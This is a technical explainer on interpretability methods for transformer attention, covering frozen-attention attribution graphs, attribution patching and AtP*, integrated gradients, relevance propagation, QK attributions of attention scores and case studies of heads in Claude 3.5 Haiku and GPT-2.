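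The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on its prompt, but only because the error terms correct the transcoder's mistakes, so this agreement is no evidence that the two models work the same way. A harder test leaves out the error terms and lets the attention layers compute their patterns as usual. The test used prompts that an 18-layer research model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder for that model, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them.

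In a graph, an error term is a node with no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

### What freezing leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which it mattered little why the model attended where it did. They write that on many other prompts, leaving out this information makes their graphs "essentially useless". These include prompts where the model repeats a name from earlier in the text or picks one of several lettered answers.

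The omission is less obvious when the rest of a graph makes sense. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and run through features that promote each word's first letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where later heads attend, but a graph with frozen attention patterns cannot show whether they are right.

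Freezing does much less harm when the main computation happens in the MLP layers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, attention brings information about both numbers to the equals sign, and MLP features there combine it. The graph shows one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the first pathway and left the others mostly intact, as expected from the graph. The model then answered 98 instead of 95.

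Anthropic estimates that its method's graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, though it says the share is hard to quantify. Frozen attention explains only some of the failures, since error nodes and overly complicated graphs also cause them.

Freezing the attention pattern also limits what researchers can conclude about other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues use the fixed connections between features at the same position to study how features interact in general, but they leave out connections through attention heads. They could compute a connection through each head, but it would be of little use unless they also knew when and where that head attends.

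### When an intervention changes the pattern

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features respond as predicted. They hold the attention patterns at their original values in these experiments too, so some of the predictions are almost certain to succeed. With the patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is a fixed linear function, which the edge already describes. The test mainly shows whether the effects continue correctly through further features.

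On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size. They froze the attention patterns in the original model as well, so the comparison could not detect errors from freezing attention, and the figures measure how well the graphs describe a model with fixed attention patterns.

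In the toy head, removing the key feature with the pattern frozen would leave the output at 0.982, which would confirm that the removal has no effect. If the pattern were recomputed, the output would fall to 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the negative of its original value instead of removing it. Doing this to the key feature changes the first score to −4 and, if the pattern is recomputed, the output to 0.018.

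The prediction can also be wrong for a feature that the graph does include. If the second token's value is changed to −1, and a single feature supplies both the value and the score of the first token, the output is 0.964. Removing that feature with the pattern frozen leaves only the second token's small share, so the output is −0.018. If the pattern is recomputed, the second token receives half the attention and the output is −0.5. The graph predicts the direction of the effect correctly but underestimates its size by about a third.

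Real heads also redirect their attention in response to interventions. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 small. When researchers disable a head that copies a name to the output, heads in later layers compensate, apparently by changing where they attend. Freezing the later heads' attention patterns would suppress this compensation and make the model seem to depend on the disabled head more than it does.

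*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tries the frozen-pattern method on the task from Dunefsky and colleagues' case study, which is to complete a date range with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced this ability in GPT-2 small to MLP neurons that suppress years before the first date and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 49,152 features per layer and drew a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then measured which final years the most influential features promote for about 100 different starting years.

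The features in the graph were relevant, but they looked less orderly than the neurons. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" is most active just before large years in ordinary text. In the test prompts, however, it mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it can favour 62 after a start of 90. Another feature has an effect only when the starting year is 11. A third promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no clear use in the task. Goodfire suggests the mismatch may have arisen because it examined each feature in isolation or because it selected the features from a single prompt.

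Goodfire chose the task because it relies heavily on MLP layers, which makes the replication a favourable case for frozen patterns. The replication also does not test what happens when patterns change, because Goodfire computed a new set of patterns for each starting year and did not intervene on any features. Goodfire studied only features at the last position and left interactions between positions for later work.

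Other groups have also reimplemented the method, and Lindsey and colleagues report that these replications reproduce many of the original findings on small open models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, activates features for Texas as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". By the time of their review, users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. An extension that covers attention already existed, but nobody had yet reproduced it on an open model.

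### Attribution patching

Gradients came into circuit analysis before these graphs, as a faster substitute for activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. For a component $n$, prompts $x$ and $x'$, and a measure of the output $L$, the effect is

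$$I(n) = L\big(x \text{ with } n \text{ set to } n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

Nanda's example uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The second prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the answer becomes "John". If copying one head's output between the runs changes the answer, the head carries information about which name appears twice. What the two prompts have in common, such as the need for a name, cancels out.

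Each measurement takes a forward pass, which becomes expensive when there are many components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial n}$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimates that it reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 for the heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

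In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the measured effects for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream at a position. Normalisation is one cause of the error for the residual stream. Making a vector longer does not change its normalised version, so the gradient estimate leaves out any part of a replacement that points along the original vector. This matters little when replacing one head's output, which is usually almost at right angles to the stream, but it matters a great deal when replacing the whole stream. Nanda suggests treating the normalisation factors as constants, as the local replacement model does.

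The results for queries and keys depend on a careful choice of prompts. In the John and Mary task, the heads that copy the answer attend to an earlier name that has not been repeated. Each head needs both the query, which carries information about which name was repeated, and the keys, which carry information about where each name is. The two prompts start with the same names in the same places, so the relevant keys are already correct and replacing the query is enough. If the second prompt used different names, the new query would not fit the old keys. An estimate that varies one activation at a time cannot detect an effect that requires changing two, and neither can activation patching unless the researcher replaces both together.

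Saturation, by contrast, causes errors only in the gradient approximation. How accurately the gradient predicts a change depends on the starting attention weight. The figures below are for a head attending to two tokens.

| Change in the weight | Actual difference | Gradient's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.982 to 0.5 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| From 0.5 to 0.982 | +0.48 | +1.00 |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | +0.40 | +0.36 |

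The first row shows the toy head losing its key feature, and the second shows the same change in reverse. Nanda considers overestimates the lesser problem, because researchers can check the highest-ranked components by activation patching and discard the mistakes, but they won't check an important component if its estimate is close to zero. Nanda therefore expected the method to do badly when a circuit depends on a few attention weights that start close to 0 or 1.

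### Recomputing the softmax

To recover the queries and keys that saturation hides, Kramár and colleagues developed a corrected method, AtP*. It computes the effect of a new query or key on the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after. For a query at position $i$, it combines the query from the second prompt with the keys from the first, applies the softmax to get new weights $A'_{ij}$, and estimates the effect as

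$$\hat I(q_i) = \sum_j \big(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

In the toy head, the new weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the gradients with respect to the weights are the values, 1 and 0. The estimate is −0.482, which is exact because the toy output is linear in the weights.

Keys take more work than queries because a query affects only its own row of the attention pattern, while a key affects the row of every later position that can attend to it. Recomputing those rows separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a way to do it in time proportional to the square, like attention itself, and the corrections for all queries and keys together take less compute than two forward passes.

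AtP* also corrects an error that arises when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total falls to 0.001 and the component looks unimportant. To disturb such cancellations, AtP* repeats the estimate once for each layer of the model, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. This adds a backward pass for every layer. On a prompt in which Pythia-12B had to name the country of Barcelona, with Beijing as the alternative city, this correction improved the estimates for attention components less than recomputing the softmax did.

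Kramár and colleagues measured how much computation each method needed to find and confirm the most important components in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching did better than the alternatives, which mostly replaced groups of components together, and AtP* did better still. Both were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated passages, where almost everything differs between the two runs. Because AtP* can still miss components, Kramár and colleagues also replaced random subsets of the low-ranked ones to put a statistical upper limit on the largest undetected effect.

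The exact step covers only the head whose own query or key changes. The effect of changing a neuron in an earlier layer may pass through the softmaxes of many later heads, where the estimate still relies on the gradient. The estimate can therefore still miss components that feed into a saturated head.

AtP* also uses activation patching as its ground truth, so it handles redundancy the same way. In the earlier example, where two features each add 5 to a score, recomputing the softmax correctly shows that removing one feature has a tiny effect, but it doesn't reveal that removing both has a large one. Because AtP* works with whole queries and keys, it can show that a query matters but not which property of the text the query selects for.

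### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by taking gradients at many points instead of one. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The contributions of all inputs add up to the full change in $f$. The technique is older than language-model interpretability, and in 2024 researchers began using it to score the connections between a transformer's components.

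If only the toy head's key feature varies, the line runs from a score of 0 to 4, through the steep part of the softmax. The integral is 0.482, the feature's true effect, and an average over five evenly spaced points matches it to three decimals. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass, so the method loses some of the speed that made gradients attractive.

When several inputs vary together, integrated gradients divides their joint effect among them. Moving the toy head's key and value features from zero to their actual strengths at the same rate assigns 0.831 to the value feature and 0.151 to the key feature, which add up to the output of 0.982. Removing the value and key features one at a time gives effects of 0.982 and 0.482 respectively. These add up to far more than the output because the key feature only matters when the value feature is present. Both pairs of numbers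 are correct, but they measure different things. For the two features that each add 5 to a score, integrated gradients assigns 0.25 to each. This reveals the redundancy that separate removals hide, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing either feature alone.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. It starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of each operation in turn, replacing the derivative with a rule for each kind of operation. In a sum, each term receives a share in proportion to its size. An activation function such as GeLU passes on everything it receives, even where its slope is close to zero. In a product, each of the two factors can receive half. Halving prevents the double counting described earlier, in which the gradient attributed 360 to an input that fed both the query and the key of a score of 180. The input now receives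 90 through the query and 90 through the key, or 180 in total.

These methods differ in how they handle the softmax. RelP (2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with relevance coefficients and treats the attention pattern as a constant. All of an attention head's relevance therefore goes through the values, and none reaches the queries or keys. In the toy head, the value feature gets 0.982 and the key feature gets 0, as in an attribution graph. The rule avoids noise from saturated gradients by leaving out the part of the model where they arise.

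AttnLRP, from 2024, does pass relevance through the softmax. It first divides each product of weight and value equally, then approximates the softmax by a linear function around the current scores. With $R$ for relevance, each score receives

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(A_j) - A_j \sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

In the toy head, the first token's value and its attention weight each get 0.491. The score receives only 0.035 of the weight's 0.491. The other 0.456 belongs to the constant term of the linear approximation, so no feature receives it. The bracket contains the same factor $1 - A_j$ that makes the gradient vanish, so a saturated head still passes almost nothing back to the features that directed its attention.

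The rule multiplies each score by its own gradient, so adding a constant to all the scores also changes the relevance of each one, although it leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding 100 to both scores raises the relevance of the first from 0.035 to 0.918 and lowers that of the second from 0 to −0.883, while their sum stays at 0.035.

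## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Gradients and relevance propagation both work badly at the softmax, but the attention score that goes into it is simpler. The score is linear in the query position's residual stream when the key position's is held fixed, and vice versa. Researchers can therefore write both residual streams as sums of features and split the score exactly into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this split a QK attribution and uses it to explain why attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do, which attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns leave out.

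### Multiplying out the score

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at each layer. It describes the stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a z^{(i)}_a d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $z^{(i)}_a$ is the activation of feature $a$, $d_a$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is the autoencoder's bias, which is the same at every position, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this for both positions in the formula for the attention score gives

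$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_a z^{(i)}_a d_a + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{T} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_c z^{(j)}_c d_c + b + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, the contribution of query feature $a$ and key feature $c$ is

$$z^{(i)}_a\, z^{(j)}_c\; \frac{d_a^{T}\, W_{QK}\, d_c}{\sqrt d}$$

The fraction depends only on trained weights, so each head has one fixed coefficient for each pair of features. A pair raises the score if its coefficient is positive and lowers the score if it is negative.

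Bias and error also form products with the features and with each other, which makes nine kinds of term:

| | Key feature | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature | Two properties match or clash | The same for every key | Unexplained |
| Query-side bias | A standing preference for certain tokens | The same for every key | Unexplained |
| Query-side error | Unexplained | The same for every key | Unexplained |

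In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already written attention scores in GPT-2 small as sums over pairs of features. One head they studied attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of a bias term.

The terms in the middle column don't affect the attention pattern. As an example, suppose a head's query is at the second "Aunt" in a text and the head can attend to three earlier tokens, "Sally", "Tom" and "sad". Two query features are active: "Aunt", with activation 2, and "name comes next", with activation 1. There are two key features: "name of an aunt", which has activation 1 on "Sally" only, and "first name", which has activation 1 on "Sally" and "Tom" only. The head has a coefficient of 1.5 for "Aunt" with "name of an aunt", 1 for "name comes next" with "first name", and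 0 for the other two pairs. "Name comes next" also contributes 5 through the key-side bias.

| Contribution | "Sally" | "Tom" | "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" with "name of an aunt" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Name comes next" with "first name" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Name comes next" with key-side bias | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention score | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Attention weight | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |

The bias term is the largest contribution to each of the three scores and makes up more than half of the score for "Sally". Without it, the scores would be 4, 1 and 0, but the weights would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

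Removing the first row instead lowers the score for "Sally" to 6, and "Sally" and "Tom" then each get 0.422 of the attention. The second row raises the scores for "Sally" and "Tom" equally, so it draws attention away from "sad" without favouring either name. Kamath and colleagues list contributions by size, which would put the bias term first here.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates out much of this constant part in advance. Its features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers at once. Before training the crosscoder, the method subtracts the average activation at each position in the text, so the features describe only how a particular text differs from the average. The score then has four parts:

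- The average query with the average key shows whether the head attends to the whole text evenly or only to the last few tokens.
- The average query with the specific key shows which tokens attract the head's attention whatever the query is.
- The specific query with the average key shows which queries raise scores in general. In practice this part is usually almost the same for every key, so it disappears in the softmax.
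- The specific query with the specific key contains the pairs of features that match or clash in this text.

The paper reports that the coefficients in the last part are quite sparse. In its example, one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other.

Induction heads can be used to check the method because researchers already know how they work. Ge and colleagues studied the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", in which GPT-2 small predicts "M" after the second "Web". The largest contributions to the induction head's score came from a "Web" feature on the query side and a feature at the first "M" that represents tokens following "Web". They then traced the second feature back to a previous-token head, so the explanation in terms of features matches the standard account of induction.

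### Finding the heads that matter

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if the head affected the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore first work out how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph, which they call a head loading.

Head loadings are hard to compute in a graph made with transcoders, because an edge can cross many layers. At each layer a path can take any of the $H$ heads or none, so $L$ layers give up to $(H+1)^L$ paths, or about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ for 32 heads and 10 layers. The backward pass that computes an edge gives only the sum of the paths' contributions. Cross-layer transcoders don't remove the problem.

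Kamath and colleagues avoid long paths by placing features often enough that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They call this checkpointing, and tried three ways to do it:

1. Replace the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features travel through weighted combinations of heads instead of chains of heads.
2. Train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and add their features to the transcoder graph.
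3. Train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers.

They chose the third, an autoencoder on the residual stream, because it describes the model's actual state afresh at each layer. With the other two, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

This choice helps explain attention but makes the MLP layers less tractable. Each edge between adjacent layers is now the sum of the contributions that pass through attention, through the MLP and directly along the residual stream. The MLP contribution is a gradient through the model's original neurons, so it no longer has the fixed, linear connections of a transcoder. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be impossible to interpret, or valid only very close to the prompt.

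For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$z_s\, z_t\; A^{h}_{ij}\,\big(d_t \cdot W^{h}_{OV}\, d_s\big)$$

This calculation uses the target feature's decoder direction, whereas the edges of a transcoder graph use its encoder direction. A transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model, but Kamath and colleagues use an autoencoder's encoder only to measure how active a feature is.

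Suppose both activations are 1. One head has an attention weight of 0.8 and a bracket of 0.5, so its loading is 0.4. A second head has an attention weight of 0.1 and a bracket of 1.5, so its loading is 0.15. The first head accounts for most of the edge, even though the second would transmit the feature more strongly at the same attention weight.

This formula still uses the recorded attention weight, so the graph keeps its frozen pattern. A researcher adds the QK attribution to the graph as a separate explanation. To do this, they pick an edge between two positions, find the heads with the largest loadings, and list the main pairs of features behind each head's score. Finding the heads and listing the feature pairs are both necessary because, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes, the features that matter for a head's output are not necessarily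 the ones that determine its attention score.

### Repeating a name

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". With frozen attention, the graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but did not show why the model attended to that token.

Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried this edge. Two effects raised their scores, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. The second effect depends on a feature at "Sally" that marks it as an aunt's name, so an earlier head must have moved that information from the first "Aunt". The heads that moved it attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side matches a feature on the key side for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

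This differs slightly from the textbook account, in which the earlier head attends to the previous token. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the effect of position, though they expect it to matter. If a text contained several titles with names, "Sally" would need to attend to the nearest title, and matching a name to a title would not be enough to select it.

To test the explanation, they took the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Removing the features stopped the repetition completely, and the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

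The experiment needed surprisingly many heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. This fits their suspicion and resembles the behaviour of the backup heads that Nanda describes in GPT-2 small. The few heads with the clearest explanations may therefore not be enough to account for the model's behaviour.

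A variant of the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute independently to the attention score. A query-side "Mary" feature matches a key-side feature for tokens that follow "Mary", and a query-side feature for names of aunts and uncles matches the same kind of feature on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak.

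A rank-1 head could not produce this result. It gives each query feature and each key feature one number, and a pair's score is the product of its two numbers. If both matching pairs are strong, all four numbers are large, so the cross terms must be strong too. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the interactions have a rank of at least 2, and call even this a dramatic oversimplification because they saw several other kinds of pairs contributing at once. One kind paired the query-side bias with general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

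### Opposites and multiple choice

For the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is '"), the model answers *grand*. The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Ameisen and colleagues had suspected that attention heads were turning meanings into their opposites, but could not confirm this or explain what would make such heads act on this prompt.

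Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace the edges to a limited set of heads, and their QK attributions suggested that at least two mechanisms direct those heads' attention. They then suppressed features for "opposite" on the query side, which made the model much less likely to answer *grand*. It began to predict *petit* itself or near-synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The experiment helps explain when these heads act, but the change from "small" to "large" happens in their OV circuits, which QK attributions don't describe.

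The original graphs failed more clearly on multiple-choice questions. One prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the list, but didn't show how the model picked the right option. Ameisen and colleagues had found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features mattered. The team guessed that the model first copies the letter "B" to the tokens of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature then attracts attention from the end of the prompt. They also considered that a shared identifying vector might link each letter to its option.

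The QK attributions supported a central part of the guess. In the heads that carry the answer, "correct answer" features on the key side interact with the query-side bias and with query features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency is stronger when the model has to give one. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B, both alone and while adding them to option A or C, and report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

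They had less success explaining where the "correct answer" features come from. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the comparison further.

*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how general this mechanism is. A model reads from left to right, so it cannot mark an option as correct while reading it if the options come before the question. The post tests three Llama 3 models, each on a type of question that the model answers with at least 90% accuracy in either order. Nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the right answer in both orders, even though the model can mark the correct option while reading it only when the question comes first.

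This is good evidence against the mark as a complete explanation for those models, but weaker evidence against the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Kamath and colleagues tested on a prompt with the question first. A head can also attend to the right option for different reasons. Its key may contain a mark of correctness when the question comes first, and its query may contain the answer to look for when the question comes last. QK attributions for both orders could distinguish these cases, but the post compares only the heads.

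### Heads that compare two tokens

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong inputs from the "banana" token, mostly from general features for nouns. These inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but the differences didn't explain why the prompts activated different features.

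Different heads carried the edge in the two prompts. Kamath and colleagues call those in the yellow prompt concordance heads and those in the red prompt discordance heads. Both kinds attend from the colour to "banana". The pairing of yellow and banana features raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while the pairing of red and banana does the reverse. When a head attends, its OV circuit writes the corresponding result, match or mismatch. The comparison happens in the QK circuit, which a graph with frozen attention patterns omits.

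In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues changed only the query-side input to these heads, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind also reversed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, and that a single mismatch is enough to reject it, just as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. They did not identify what each head checks, so this remains a conjecture.

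The same heads seem to check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with the features for "5" or "6" at the second number. The "5" feature contributes positively in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads, and the "6" feature does the reverse. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. Kamath and colleagues report attention patterns and attributions for this prompt but no interventions, so the evidence is weaker than for the banana example.

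The weights provide some support that does not depend on a prompt. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $v^T W_{QK}\, v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$. So when the query and key share the direction $v$, a positive $\lambda$ raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, as expected if concordance heads attend to matches and discordance heads attend to mismatches.

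### Pairs that lower the score

A later study of multiple choice shows how much can depend on negative contributions. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, Goel and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they put a statement of harmful intent before each question.

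The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, but the heads that select answers no longer reliably attended to the right option. Their scores still included a positive contribution from "correct answer" keys, but also a negative one from key-side features for harmful phrases paired with a query-side feature for refusing and offering an alternative. Together, these contributions made the two options' scores similar, and the wrong option often scored slightly higher.

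The researchers compared the strength of this interaction with that of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs in a typical answer-selection head and found it was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. The comparison helps because a coefficient has no natural scale for judging whether it is large or small. The researchers had expected the refusal feature to act directly against the "correct answer" feature, but that pair had a negligible coefficient.

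Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which is strong evidence that it acts through attention. Suppressing the key-side feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. If this one pair of features explained everything, raising the correct option's score would have the same effect as lowering the wrong option's score by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also found that parts of the activations that their features do not reconstruct interact with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out.

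### From the score to the pattern

Kamath and colleagues state that their method does not directly explain the attention pattern, which depends on competition between positions. In the numerical example, suppose we replace "Tom" with "Polly", another aunt's name with the same features as "Sally". The contributions to the score for "Sally" are still 3, 1 and 5, but its attention weight falls from 0.936 to 0.495.

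For any two positions, the comparison is exact. The softmax gives

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

so subtracting the contributions at one key from those at another explains the ratio of their weights. In the original example, "Sally" receives about 20 times as much attention as "Tom", and the first row of the table accounts for all of it. The weight itself still depends on all the other positions.

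Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions at every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects and still have to find them by inspection. The number of terms makes this laborious. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per position, which gives about 10,000 pairs for one head, one query and one key, or about 10 million pairs per head for a query that can attend to 1,000 tokens. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work that trained autoencoders to keep the number of interacting pairs small. The website Neuronpedia now lists the features and pairs that contribute most to the attention of some units in a replacement model of Qwen3-1.7B. A short list can still mislead if many small contributions decide the outcome, or if large positive and negative ones nearly cancel. *Extracting Rule-based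 Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* leaves rules that depend on such a balance to future work.

The sum is also more complicated in most current models than in the formula above. With rotary position embeddings, the product of query and key includes a rotation that depends on the distance between them, so a pair of features has a different coefficient at each distance. The product of the two biases also varies with distance, so it no longer cancels in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for plain attention and expect it to extend to the common variants. Normalisation also makes the key-side bias vary slightly between keys, because it divides the stream at each position by a different factor.

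As in the local replacement model, error terms make the sum exact however poor the features are. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how much of the difference in score between positions comes from interpretable features, which Kamath and colleagues do not quantify in their case studies.

Their interventions are better evidence, especially those that change only the queries or keys of chosen heads and then measure both the attention and the answer. These show that certain features direct attention on the prompts tested, but not what a head does on other prompts. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on one prompt and say they don't generally expect that to be their only role. Even within a single role, attributions for individual examples can fail to reveal the rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from the last three digits of a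 year to the initial 1. The attributions suggested that it does so for any year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

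## What single heads do across ordinary text

Researchers usually discover an attention head while studying one task and then name it after that task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this practice, partly because one head can do several unrelated things. For example, earlier work described the head that links the two halves of a year as one that measures the width of a line. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine single heads over a large sample of text, and report case studies of four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their experience, what a head does across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

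### The tool

HeadVis opens with a scatter plot of the model's heads. A researcher can arrange them by layer or by measures such as how much they attend to the previous token or how evenly they spread their attention. Heads with extreme values often do something interpretable. Selecting a head shows passages from the dataset, grouped by the largest attention weight they contain, and hovering over a token shows which tokens the head attends to from that position.

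To check whether a head has separate behaviours, HeadVis takes the token pairs for which the head writes its largest outputs, collects the query, key and output vectors for each pair, and plots them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use these plots only to generate hypotheses, because a direction with high variance may have little effect on the attention score.

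A researcher can also request QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens. The OV attributions split the head's output into pairs, each consisting of a feature at the attended token and a feature that the head writes. Anthropic's internal version also accepts new sentences and can rank all heads by how strongly they attend between two chosen tokens.

### A head that matches rhymes

Induction heads were the easiest case. HeadVis finds them with an induction score, which is a head's average attention weight on the token pairs it would need to attend to for literal copying. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers also match similar text. The score counts only exact repeats, so it leaves out these looser matches.

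In a poem, one such head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" has not occurred before, so a literal induction head would find nothing to match. The fuzzy matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, where the attributions pair a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the OV circuit then reads that the attended token is a line break and promotes a line break as the next token.

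Other heads of this kind match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, or words across languages. The textbook mechanism therefore still holds on ordinary text if features replace tokens.

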